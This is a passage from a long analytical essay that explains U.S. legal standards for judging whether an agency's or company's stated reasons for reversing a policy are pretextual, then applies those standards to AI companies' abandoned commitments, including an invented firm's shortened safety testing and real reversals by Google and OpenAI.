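All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but they split 5–4 over the detachable belts. Drivers of Volkswagen Rabbits had worn automatic belts 84% of the time and manual ones 34%. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars with automatic belts would not start unless the belt was fastened. White accepted that, but thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, while a manual belt has to be fastened on every trip. Rehnquist, for the four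 dissenters on this point, found the explanation adequate. He added that NHTSA's new view "seems to be related to the election of a new President", and that an election is a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering a program's costs and benefits.

### What *Fox* requires

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which can fine broadcasters for indecency, had long tolerated a single swearword used as an exclamation. It changed its policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore during the Golden Globe Awards. It then found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent under the new policy but imposed no penalty. The Second Circuit set the findings aside under its rule that an agency changing a policy had to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new policy would serve the statute at least as well.

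The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009) rejected that standard by five votes to four. Scalia wrote that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act calls for closer review just because an agency has changed its mind. He set out what it does have to do:

1. It must show that it knows it is changing its position. It may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force.
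2. It must give good reasons for the new policy, which must be lawful. It doesn't have to prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one.
3. It must believe that the new policy is better, but a conscious change "adequately indicates" that it does.
4. It must explain more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

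The FCC met these requirements. It had declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and spared the broadcasters a penalty because they had not had fair notice. It reasoned that even a single swearword can offend, that a blanket exemption would encourage more swearing, and that technology had made bleeping easier. Scalia did not require studies of the harm to children, because nobody could run a controlled experiment that exposed some children to indecent broadcasts for years.

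The third requirement barely tests sincerity. Officials can knowingly adopt a policy they think is worse, for instance because legislators have threatened them. Scalia noted, in a part of his opinion that only three other justices joined, that "significant political pressure from Congress" had spurred the FCC's change, and he did not treat this as a defect.

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argued soon after the ruling that an agency should have to explain why it changed its policy, as well as the new policy itself. One of the FCC's reasons was that swearwords are offensive. They were as offensive in 1990 as in 2004, so this supports a strict policy but doesn't explain why the FCC adopted one when it did. The FCC's other reason, that bleeping had become easier, is at least a reason to change.

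### A silent change and a late memo

The Labor Department failed Scalia's test in a dispute over overtime pay. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) recounts that in 1978 the department interpreted a statutory exemption to cover "service advisors", who sell repairs at car dealerships. Dealers therefore did not have to pay them overtime. In 2011 the department issued a regulation that reversed this and gave almost no explanation. Dealers had by then spent decades setting pay on the old understanding. The justices held, by six votes to two, that the department had not given the reasoned explanation that this reliance called for. They told the lower court to interpret the statute without giving the regulation the deference agencies then received. (The Court abolished that kind of deference in 2024, but agencies still have to explain their reversals.)

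Reliance was also central to the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). Under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program the Obama administration created in 2012, people who had entered the country unlawfully as children could apply for two years' protection from deportation, which also made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. About 700,000 people had used the program. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it because the attorney general had advised her that it was illegal. His advice relied on a Fifth Circuit ruling against a related program.

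Roberts, writing for a 5–4 majority, pointed out that the Fifth Circuit had objected to the benefits, so Duke's reason applied only to them. She could have ended the benefits and still declined to deport people, but she had not discussed that option, just as NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags alone. She also had not considered how people had relied on the program when they enrolled in college, took jobs or started families.

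Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, had addressed some of these points in a memo in June 2018, while the case was in the courts. Roberts refused to consider her new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision and given new reasons for it, but she had chosen to defend Duke's decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. Kavanaugh disagreed because he thought the memo did elaborate on Duke's explanation and was not the kind of later rationale that judges must ignore (LexisNexis, 2020). In *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, the law professor Benjamin Eidelson (2020), who had co-written a brief for some of the challengers, called the majority's refusal sound.

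Kavanaugh had a reasonable point, because a Cabinet secretary, unlike a lawyer in court, has the authority to make policy. If Nielsen had reissued the same memo as a new decision, the Court would have had to consider it. But officials who defend an old decision during a lawsuit already know which conclusion they need to support. Nielsen's memo showed that the department could think of more reasons for ending DACA, which is weak evidence that Duke had acted on them nine months earlier.

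### Vague promises

The Supreme Court restated the doctrine in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Alito, writing for all nine justices, reduced it to two questions. Judges first ask whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, they ask whether the agency showed that it knew it was making a change and gave good reasons for it, taking account of any serious reliance on the old policy.

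The case arose after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected more than a million applications to sell flavored e-cigarette products. The agency had told manufacturers that they did not need any specific type of study. It then rejected two companies' applications partly because they had no randomized trial, no study that followed the same users over time, and no other evidence it considered strong enough. The Fifth Circuit called this a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review.

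Alito saw no change of policy. The FDA had hedged its advice so heavily that it was "hard to find in all this verbiage any specific commitments". It had warned that reviews of published research were weaker evidence, and had never promised they would be enough. Alito also concluded that the companies' hopes about which products the FDA would target first did not count as serious reliance.

The FDA had been more definite about marketing plans. It told manufacturers that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be "critical", but then did not read them. It no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because it had read similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. The justices sent the question of whether the error was harmless back to the Fifth Circuit. Alito wrote that judges should generally return a badly reasoned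 decision to the agency even when it might well decide the same way again, but not when the error clearly made no difference.

The companies also suspected that the FDA had applied a secret standard. In an internal memo of July 9, 2021, officials had called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw". They replaced it with a softer memo on August 17, which they withdrew eight days later. Alito acknowledged that the withdrawal raised the question of whether the FDA was hiding its real criteria. But the FDA said the memos had played no part in its decisions. Alito accepted this under the presumption of regularity because the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

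### One reversal, explained twice

Suppose an agency regulates steam boilers in laundries. In 2015 it capped their pressure at 80 pounds per square inch, after finding that boilers running above that level burst three times as often. Developers then built apartments next to laundries, relying on the cap. In 2026 the agency raises the cap to 100.

In a bad explanation, the agency "clarifies" that laundries may use pressures "consistent with modern practice" and adds that this will help small businesses. It does not admit that it is changing its policy. Helping small businesses may be a good reason, but the agency ignores its own finding about bursting, the people who live next door, and the option of raising the cap only for boilers with automatic shutoff valves. When the neighbors sue, the agency's lawyers argue that these valves have made bursting rare. Even if that is true and officials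 had it in mind, the judge will disregard it because the agency did not say so when it decided.

In a good explanation, the agency says that it is reversing its 2015 decision and that its earlier finding was based on boilers without shutoff valves. Inspectors have since followed 4,000 boilers with valves for five years, and those running between 80 and 100 pounds burst no more often than the rest. The agency therefore raises the cap for boilers with valves and keeps it at 80 for the others. It gives the neighbors a year's notice, orders protective walls where apartments are within 50 feet, and explains why it thinks these measures are enough.

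A judge would almost certainly uphold the second version. But suppose the agency's head had promised a laundry chain a higher cap before anyone looked at the inspection data. The announcement would not reveal this, and the neighbors could not question her without first producing strong evidence of bad faith.

### Insincerity or bad drafting

The aftermath of *Chenery* supports the view that agencies learn from these rules only how to write better explanations. *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, a later appeals court opinion, records that the commission heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. This time the commission relied on its own experience with reorganizations. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947, so the managers lost their shares despite having won in 1943. Frankfurter had seen that a different explanation could change the result. A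 week before the first ruling, he agreed in a letter to the chief justice that a general rule based on the commission's experience would have created "a totally different situation" (Frankfurter, 1943). He preferred only to hint at this in the opinion, because the commission might take anything plainer as an invitation to issue such a rule.

An agency that has to reconsider a decision can also change it. In 1984, after *State Farm*, the Transportation Department brought back a requirement for automatic protection, though it would lapse if enough states passed seatbelt laws. A new secretary had taken over by then, so the ruling may not have been the only cause.

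The rules also make it harder to write an explanation without facts to support it. The boiler agency can't cite five years of inspections if nobody carried them out, and officials who invent the data risk being exposed by an inspector. An agency that wants to hide its real reason may find no evidence for a more respectable one. But such evidence often exists, because policies that officials adopt for political reasons can also have real advantages.

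An adequate explanation is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and an inadequate one is somewhat stronger evidence against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the stated reason is not the real one in 20% of reversals, and that agencies explain 70% of those reversals adequately, compared with 90% of the rest. An adequate explanation then lowers the chance that the stated reason is false from 20% to about 16%, and an inadequate one raises it to 43%. Even after an inadequate explanation, the stated reason is more likely than not to be the real one, so a court that rejects an explanation has not shown that anyone lied. The Labor Department, for example, may only have been careless about the service advisors.

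A specific explanation from an agency, like one from an employer, gives people something to check later. The boiler agency has said that shutoff valves made the higher cap safe. If the valves start to fail and the agency leaves the cap at 100, or if it raises the cap for boilers without valves, the neighbors will have good reason to doubt that it acted because of the valves.

But *White Lion* gives agencies a motive to avoid being specific. The FDA faced legal trouble over the marketing plans, which it had plainly called critical, but not over the scientific studies, where its advice was vague. An agency's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should promise as little as possible, so that it has less to explain if it later changes its policy.

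## Which legal standards carry over to AI companies

Judges developed their tests of pretext to assess the reasons given by employers, prosecutors and government agencies, and some of those tests may not work on an AI company. Suppose Ostrey, an invented AI company, promises in 2025 to give outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release, even if a competitor gets to market first. In 2026, eleven days after a rival launches a model, Ostrey cuts the period to two weeks and says automated tests now find the same problems faster.

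The argument for judging Ostrey's reason as a court would has five premises:

1. Ostrey owes people a reason for the change.
2. People can get evidence of why Ostrey made it.
3. Some motives for the change would be improper, and observers can say which.
4. There are comparators, similar decisions that the same reason should have affected.
5. There is a sensible starting presumption about whether to believe the company.

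All five premises are roughly true of Ruth's suit. Each is weaker for Ostrey, but a weak premise rules out only the tests that depend on it.

### Whether a company owes anyone a reason

A private company in the United States can usually change its published policies without saying why. Most companies explain their reversals anyway, and securities law then limits what they can tell investors.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had approved a merger that would force out the minority shareholders at $42 a share. They asked those shareholders to vote for it, saying they had approved it because it offered a "high" value for the stock. Doris Sandberg alleged that the directors felt they had to recommend the merger to keep their board seats. Souter, writing for the Court, held that directors who explain a recommendation make two factual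 claims, one that they acted for the reason they gave and one about the subject of that reason, here the value of the stock. Company records can support or contradict both. A knowingly false statement of reasons can therefore violate the law if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote.

Souter added that a hidden motive alone does not create liability. If $42 had been a high price, the directors' wish to keep their seats would not have made them liable. By the same logic, if automated tests do find the same problems faster, Ostrey's investors would probably have no claim, even if Ostrey cut the testing period only to catch up with its rival. Securities law mostly does not cover pretext when the stated reason is accurate but was not why the decision was made, as with Ruth's lateness.

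The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over false or misleading statements in it without proving intent to deceive. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing home residents had written that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

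Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It is false if the speaker does not hold it, or if it includes a false fact. Her example was a chief executive who says she believes her televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology. If the televisions don't use that technology, her statement is false even if she sincerely believes their picture is the sharpest.

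A sincere opinion can also mislead investors because of what the company leaves out. If a company says its conduct is lawful, investors expect it to have consulted a lawyer and not ignored the advice. They understand that some facts may weigh against the opinion, and Kagan wrote that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved. She also thought investors reasonably infer more research from a specific opinion, such as "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse," than from a vague one about having enough stock.

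Suppose Ostrey writes in its registration statement, "We believe two weeks of testing protects the public as well as eight." If its executives think otherwise, the claim is false. If they believe it but never asked the people who run the tests, or asked and got the opposite answer, it may be misleading. *Omnicare* therefore covers some rationalizations as well as lies, and it resembles the stricter version of the honest-belief rule. An observer without legal powers can also ask what Ostrey should have checked before making the claim and whether it has shown that it did.

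Some AI companies now have to write such documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right about the second point, Anthropic is willing to do more for safety than it has told investors. The filing would then understate a possible cost to investors, but it would also give them less to complain about if the company later dropped a costly safety commitment.

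Securities law is a poor substitute for a general duty to give honest reasons, because it protects people as investors. An Ostrey shareholder may be pleased that the company caught up with its rival. Others who relied on the eight weeks, such as a hospital that uses the model, cannot sue under section 11 unless they also bought shares. Section 11 doesn't cover a blog post, and some other securities claims require investors to prove intent to deceive. Ostrey can also reduce its risk by giving no reason, since section 11 imposes no general duty to disclose the basis for an opinion.

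Sandberg's case exposed another weakness. She and the other minority shareholders ultimately lost because the merger had not needed their votes, so they could not show that the misleading request for those votes had caused their losses. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. When founders have that much control, ordinary shareholders who say the company misled them before a vote may often face the same obstacle.

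California goes further and requires some AI companies to give reasons. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a law known as SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, except for statements that it made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

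If the eight-week promise is in Ostrey's framework, Ostrey must therefore give the public a reason for dropping it. But the section does not specify how detailed the justification must be, or require it to be the reason the company acted on. The 30 days also give staff time to produce a justification after the fact. And a company can reverse many commitments that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as a promise not to show advertisements, without having to justify the change under this law.

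### Getting the evidence

Twenty-six people sued Meta over its layoffs in July 2026 but could not show how the company had decided whom to fire, even though they were much closer to the decision than most outsiders would be. Meta had announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' claim that Meta used a group of internal AI systems to make the decision, and that the systems penalized people for taking medical or family leave.

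Meta denied the allegation. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a sworn statement in which Linh Doan, a human resources director, said that human managers chose whom to lay off by neutral criteria, including job level, tenure and past performance ratings, and that AI made none of the decisions.

Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the employees had raised serious questions but, according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026), noted that "they were not in the rooms where it happened." He did not treat Doan's account as settled either, and wrote that discovery would be "necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants". The law firm Manatt's summary, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, adds that he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected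 four employees whose visas it sponsored.

The public may not learn what happened even from this suit. The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, and Reuters notes that confidentiality can keep unfavorable evidence from the public. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said at an August hearing that the record did not persuade him the employees were likely to win. He suggested arbitration, where they could pursue their request for an independent audit.

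Doan's statement could be accurate without settling the main question. Sellers notes that the complaint also mentions AI-assisted performance reviews. If those reviews marked people down for being on leave, a manager could have applied neutral criteria honestly to biased ratings, much as the hospital in *Staub* relied on biased supervisors. To find out, someone would have to trace each rating to its source.

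Ostrey's customers cannot make it explain anything, so they depend on what becomes public in other ways. Lawsuits sometimes make private documents public, as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI did. Employees may also talk. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against those who report catastrophic risks, but it may not protect someone who reveals only that managers gave a false reason for a change. Leaks are also selective, because an angry employee is more likely to pass on emails that look bad than emails that look innocent.

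A company's statements to investors can be useful here because the company has legal reasons to make them carefully. Suppose Ostrey's public announcement mentions only automated tests, while its registration statement warns that outside testing has delayed releases and caused it to lose customers. The two statements are consistent, but the second shows that Ostrey saw the delay as a commercial problem. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. An observer could cite this as evidence that the company feels competitive pressure, but not that the pressure caused any particular decision.

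An observer can also ask Ostrey specific questions, such as when it first compared the automated tests with the outside testers' results. A refusal to answer is weaker evidence of pretext than an employer's silence in court, where an employer with a lawful reason will nearly always give it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stated reason is not the real one in 20% of reversals, and that 90% of the companies responsible refuse to answer. If only 5% of honest companies also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of pretext from 20% to 82%. But if 60% of honest companies refuse, on their lawyers' advice or to protect trade secrets, the probability rises only to 27%.

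### Which motive is suspect

Title VII defines which motives a court looks for. Ostrey may lawfully seek revenue, and its investors expect it to, so observers who treated every hidden commercial motive as improper would suspect almost every business decision. But looking only for illegal motives would miss most of what worries people about reversals.

The company's commitment has to determine which motives are suspect. Ostrey promised eight weeks of testing even if a competitor got to market first, so if it cut the period because of the rival's launch, it acted on a consideration it had promised to disregard. If it instead cut the period to spend the testers' fees on protecting the model from theft, that motive would not conflict with the promise in the same way, although the stated reason would still be false.

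The terms of the promise can also make a commercial motive acceptable. If Ostrey had reserved the right to shorten testing whenever a rival released a comparable model, it could have openly cited the rival's launch. Anthropic seems to have included such a condition in its filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators, but will take other steps to pace the development of advanced AI only if the rest of the industry does too. If Anthropic later declined to slow down alone, it would be acting consistently with that statement, though people could still object to the policy.

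Observers can infer less from a vague promise. If Ostrey had promised only "appropriate" testing, nobody could say which motives it had ruled out, or perhaps whether it had reversed anything. The FDA benefited from similar vagueness in *White Lion*. Observers should also decide what a promise rules out before they read the company's explanation for dropping it. Otherwise, someone who already distrusts Ostrey could interpret the promise as excluding whatever motive Ostrey turns out to have had, just as people in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment adjusted the requirements for a police chief to suit the male candidate.

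Roberts avoided the problem in the census case because giving a contrived reason was itself a violation. Observers could object to a contrived reason from Ostrey on the same ground, since people who relied on the promised eight weeks of testing need the real reason to judge what Ostrey will do next. This objection is separate from the one about competitive pressure. If Ostrey announced that it had shortened testing to keep up with its rival, it would be honest about breaking its promise, but people would still have reason to doubt its next promise.

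Proving that the stated reason was false would not prove that competition was the real one. Ostrey might be hiding a dispute with the testing firm, a threat of a lawsuit or a security lapse that it cannot safely describe. O'Connor argued in *Reeves* that the suspected motive may be the most likely one left once the stated reason is shown to be false. That argument is weaker here, because an employer in court can lose the case by hiding a harmless reason, while a company that hides one from journalists may lose very little.

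Most reversals probably have more than one motive, so it is often useful to ask whether competition was a but-for cause, meaning that Ostrey would have kept the eight weeks if its rival had launched nothing. The September launch would look less important if Ostrey had published results from its automated tests in the spring and said it might shorten the outside testing. It would look more important if nobody outside the company had heard of those tests before the announcement, although companies often keep their plans private.

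### Finding comparators

Ostrey might have no comparators under the Eleventh Circuit's rule that they must be similar in all material respects. Few companies build the most advanced models, and fewer still have made the same promise as Ostrey. Even a competitor that kept its own eight-week testing period may have had more money, a later release date or less reliable automated tests.

Souter's comparison in *Miller-El* works better because it starts from the stated reason. Observers can ask what else Ostrey would do if it trusted its automated tests as much as it says. It might use them to shorten the outside testing of models it sells to banks, or accept their results when they show a profitable feature is unsafe. If it relies on the tests only when they save time before a launch, it is probably not acting on the reason it gave.

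An organization that gains nothing from a reversal also makes a good comparator. If a university laboratory with no product to sell also replaced eight weeks of outside testing with two because automated tests had improved, Ostrey's explanation would be more believable. The same change by several of Ostrey's rivals in the same month would support it less, because they might have been responding to shared competitive pressure rather than to the same research.

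SB 53 should make comparisons easier over time because it requires every large developer's framework to cover the same subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and uses outside evaluators. Observers will be able to see which companies weakened the same provision and how each justified it. But with few companies and many provisions, they could easily pick one comparison that makes Ostrey look bad and ignore those that don't.

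### Where to start

The usual justification for the presumption of regularity, that officials take an oath and carry out the laws, does not apply to a company. Corporate law has its own presumption, the business judgment rule, under which American courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. Unless someone rebuts this presumption, judges will not second-guess the decision, even if it lost money.

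Statutes on directors' duties can similarly emphasize good faith. Virginia's corporate code (2006) required directors to follow their "good faith judgment" of the corporation's best interests. It let them rely on reports from officers they believed to be reliable, unless they knew something that made such reliance unwarranted. Such a statute would probably protect a director of Ostrey from a shareholder's suit if the director had read an engineer's favorable report and then voted in favor of two weeks.

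Borrowing the presumption of the business judgment rule would tell the public very little about Ostrey's explanation. The rule protects directors who try to serve the company, including a director who cut the testing purely to beat a rival. Ostrey is suspected of putting its commercial interest ahead of its promise, and the rule allows that unless the directors had some other duty to keep the promise. Observers would be using a rule about loyalty to shareholders to decide whether a company had been honest with everyone else.

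The rule's exception for directors with a personal stake in a decision is more relevant. These directors generally lose the rule's protection because people judge poorly when their own interests are involved. Ostrey has a similar stake in its reversal, so it deserves less benefit of the doubt than a neutral decision-maker. But this does not justify presuming that Ostrey is lying, because almost any company that drops a costly commitment saves money, even if it has a good reason. If 95% of honest reversals and 99% of dishonest ones benefit the company, the benefit is almost no evidence of dishonesty.

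Nobody has reliable figures on how often companies give false reasons for reversals, so observers should try several starting probabilities of pretext and see whether their conclusion changes. Suppose they find three independent signs, each twice as common among pretexts as among honest reasons. A starting probability of 10% would rise to 47%, 20% to 67%, and 40% to 84%. If the conclusion depends on the starting probability, the evidence is not strong enough to persuade someone who trusts the company. Observers who choose a higher starting probability because Ostrey profited from its decision should not count the profit again as one of the signs.

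### Sorting the standards

Legal standards carry over best to AI companies when people can apply them to public statements. Most of the standards that don't carry over depend on private records or sworn testimony.

| Standard | How far it carries over | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The reason must be specific enough to challenge (*Burdine*) | Usable as it stands | Anyone can see whether the reason makes a claim that evidence could contradict. |
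| Contradictions and changed explanations (*Fuentes*) | Usable as it stands | Public statements have dates, and observers can compare them. |
| Admitting the change and dealing with earlier findings and reliance (*Fox*) | Usable as it stands | Observers need only the old commitment, the record behind it and the new announcement. |
| Weighing the signs together (the convincing mosaic) | Usable as it stands | This is a way of reasoning and needs no legal power. |
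| Judging only the reasons given at the time (*Chenery*) | Needs adapting | Observers should discount a late reason but not ignore it, because it may be true. |
| Burden-shifting (*McDonnell Douglas*) | Needs adapting | A company can often stay silent at little cost, so its silence proves less. |
| Suspicious timing (*Breeden*) | Needs adapting | The company surely knew of a rival's launch, but outsiders seldom know when it began planning the change. |
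| Comparators (*Miller-El*, *Lewis*) | Needs adapting | The company's own other decisions usually make better comparisons than its rivals' do. |
| Motivating factor and but-for cause | Needs adapting | Observers must work out the suspect motive from the commitment. |
| The honest-belief rule | Needs adapting | Observers cannot test belief directly, but can ask what the company checked, as in *Omnicare*. |
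| The presumption of regularity and the business judgment rule | Needs adapting | A range of starting probabilities should replace both. |
| Comparing the stated reason with private records (*Foster*, the census case) | Fails without a court's powers | Observers see such records only after a leak, an investigation or someone else's lawsuit. |
| Testing witnesses under oath | Fails without a court's powers | A spokesperson can decline to answer and may not know the real reason. |
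| Tracing a biased report to its source (*Staub*) | Fails without a court's powers | Outsiders rarely know who told the decision-makers what. |
| Finding the predominant purpose (*Merabishvili*) | Fails without a court's powers | Even judges with witnesses and documents struggle to rank motives. |

An outsider can therefore often show that a company explained its reversal badly, but will find it much harder to show that the explanation was a pretext. A careful company can exploit this by admitting the change, citing a specific and accurate reason, keeping to that reason and never mentioning its rival. Observers would then have little evidence of pretext unless the company's later behavior did not fit the reason, for instance if the automated tests began to miss problems and Ostrey still kept the two weeks.

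### How sure to be before acting

As with the civil standard of proof, people need more certainty before taking an action that would do more harm if they were wrong, and less when wrongly failing to act would do more harm. They also need to be clear about which claim they are assigning a probability to.

Critics can challenge Ostrey's explanation without estimating its motive. If the announcement omits the promise of eight weeks or the results of the automated tests, critics can say so and readers can check. Accusing Ostrey of lying is more serious. If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as staying silent about a real lie, a journalist should be more than 80% sure before making it. The observer in the earlier worked example put the chance of a knowing cover at 39%, which is far too low to justify the accusation. But the observer also put the chance that the stated reason did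 not drive the decision at 72%, and could fairly write that it probably did not.

Withdrawing trust requires less evidence, and no evidence of dishonesty. The hospital that uses Ostrey's model wants to know whether Ostrey will keep its next promise when keeping it is expensive. A company that sincerely talks itself out of its commitments is as unreliable for this purpose as one that lies about them. Suppose running its own checks would cost the hospital one unit, and relying on a promise that Ostrey then broke would cost it ten. The hospital should run the checks once the chance of a broken promise exceeds 10%, because the expected cost of skipping them is then more than one unit. It can also start trusting Ostrey again if the company keeps a few expensive promises, so withdrawing trust by mistake does less harm.

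Legislators considering a rule for the whole industry need to know how often companies abandon such promises, what harm follows and what the rule would cost. They do not have to decide why Ostrey acted. If voluntary testing periods tend to shrink when a rival launches a model, that may justify a legal minimum even if every company sincerely believed its explanation. A rule that only requires companies to publish their reasons costs less, so legislators could adopt it on weaker evidence.

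Punishing one company for deception requires much stronger proof, partly because officials can hide their own motives, as Lin found when the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk. Governments can also obtain evidence that journalists and customers cannot. A regulator who could demand Ostrey's test results and planning documents, and question the people who proposed the two weeks, should do so before deciding the company lied.

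## Three AI company reversals tested against the standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each dropped or weakened a public commitment that limited their business. In February 2025 Google deleted a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began by encouraging its researchers to publish and now keeps most details of its best models secret. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and gave up a commitment to pause on its own. Outsiders can ask the same questions about all three:

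1. What did the company promise, and which motives did the promise rule out?
2. What reason did it give for the change, and could evidence contradict that reason?
3. Did it admit that it was changing course?
4. Did it give different audiences the same reason, and keep to it later?
5. Did it act on the reason in similar cases?
6. Do any records show that the reason played a part?
7. Do mixed motives explain the evidence better than a single one?

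Each case below ends with one of four findings. "Supported" means the stated reason probably drove the decision. "Mixed" means it probably played a part, but so did a motive the promise had ruled out. The company may have admitted that second motive, so a mixed finding is not an accusation of lying. "Doubtful" means the stated reason probably made little difference. "Not decidable" means the public evidence fits more than one of these findings about equally well.

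### Google's weapons pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The list also included surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). News reports often omit that qualifier and describe the pledge as a ban on surveillance.

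Google did not give up all military work. It said in 2018 that it would keep helping armed forces with such things as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But the pledge had some force. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the required security certifications.)

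On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the replacement, a section on "responsible development and deployment" that promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018, from a niche research topic into something people use everywhere. They also described a global competition for AI leadership that they thought democracies should win, and said companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

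The first reason is too general to test. It would justify revising almost anything written about AI in 2018, and more powerful AI could just as well be a reason for a stricter ban on weapons. The second reason is better, because the belief that democracies need AI companies' help with defense conflicts with a weapons ban. But Manyika and Hassabis did not connect it to the ban. Their post, *Responsible AI*, presented the change as part of a regular review of Google's policies. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that the post had a section on updating the principles but did not highlight the removal of the weapons pledge, which journalists found for themselves. An agency that dropped a rule this way would have trouble under *Fox*, which requires an agency to show that it knows it is changing its position.

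Google also kept the old name for the shorter document. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes how the company was applying "our AI Principles", and a reader who remembered the 2018 version could easily have assumed that the bans were still there.

Other companies were moving in the same direction. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defense agencies that November. These changes are equally consistent with a shared change of mind about national security and a shared fear of losing government customers.

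Google's best defense is that it had reserved the right to adapt its principles, announced the update, and gave national security as a reason. The new text still refers to international law and human rights, so deleting the surveillance item may change little in practice. Google's critics have their best case on the weapons item. Google made that promise just after Maven had shown that the military wanted its technology, so the promise had to withstand military demand. If world politics had changed the company's mind, it could have said that it would now consider weapons work and explained which limits it would keep.

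The commercial motive is hard to measure. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Google, that maximum was less than 0.1% of its parent company's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Anthropic won its contract while its terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, which suggests that Google did not have to drop its pledge to get the same work. But a small first contract can lead to much larger ones, and a company might drop a ban just to show a new administration that it was willing to help.

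The finding for Google is *not decidable on public evidence*. Google may have acted out of sincere concern for national security, commercial interest, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which without emails or minutes from the decision. The finding covers only Google's motive, and the explanation itself was poor.

### OpenAI's retreat from open publication

The founders of OpenAI announced it as a nonprofit laboratory on December 11, 2015. They wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The certificate of incorporation was more guarded, providing that the corporation would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". OpenAI did not promise in either document to publish everything, but the founders also said that having no financial obligations would let them concentrate on benefiting people.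 Anyone who relied on the announcement could therefore reasonably expect OpenAI not to keep its research secret to protect a business.

Twenty-two days later, on January 2, 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to his fellow co-founders Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. He said that as they got closer to building advanced AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He worried that published research could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power build an unsafe system. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to answer a lawsuit by Musk.

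Outsiders rarely see a private record like this email. It helps OpenAI by showing that at least one founder had a safety reason for secrecy years before OpenAI had a product to protect. Like the school district's plan in *Breeden*, the reason came before the event that makes people suspicious. But the email also hurts OpenAI by showing that the founders were already discussing an end to openness three weeks after advertising it, and that one of them valued openness partly as a way to attract staff. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so they may not be typical.

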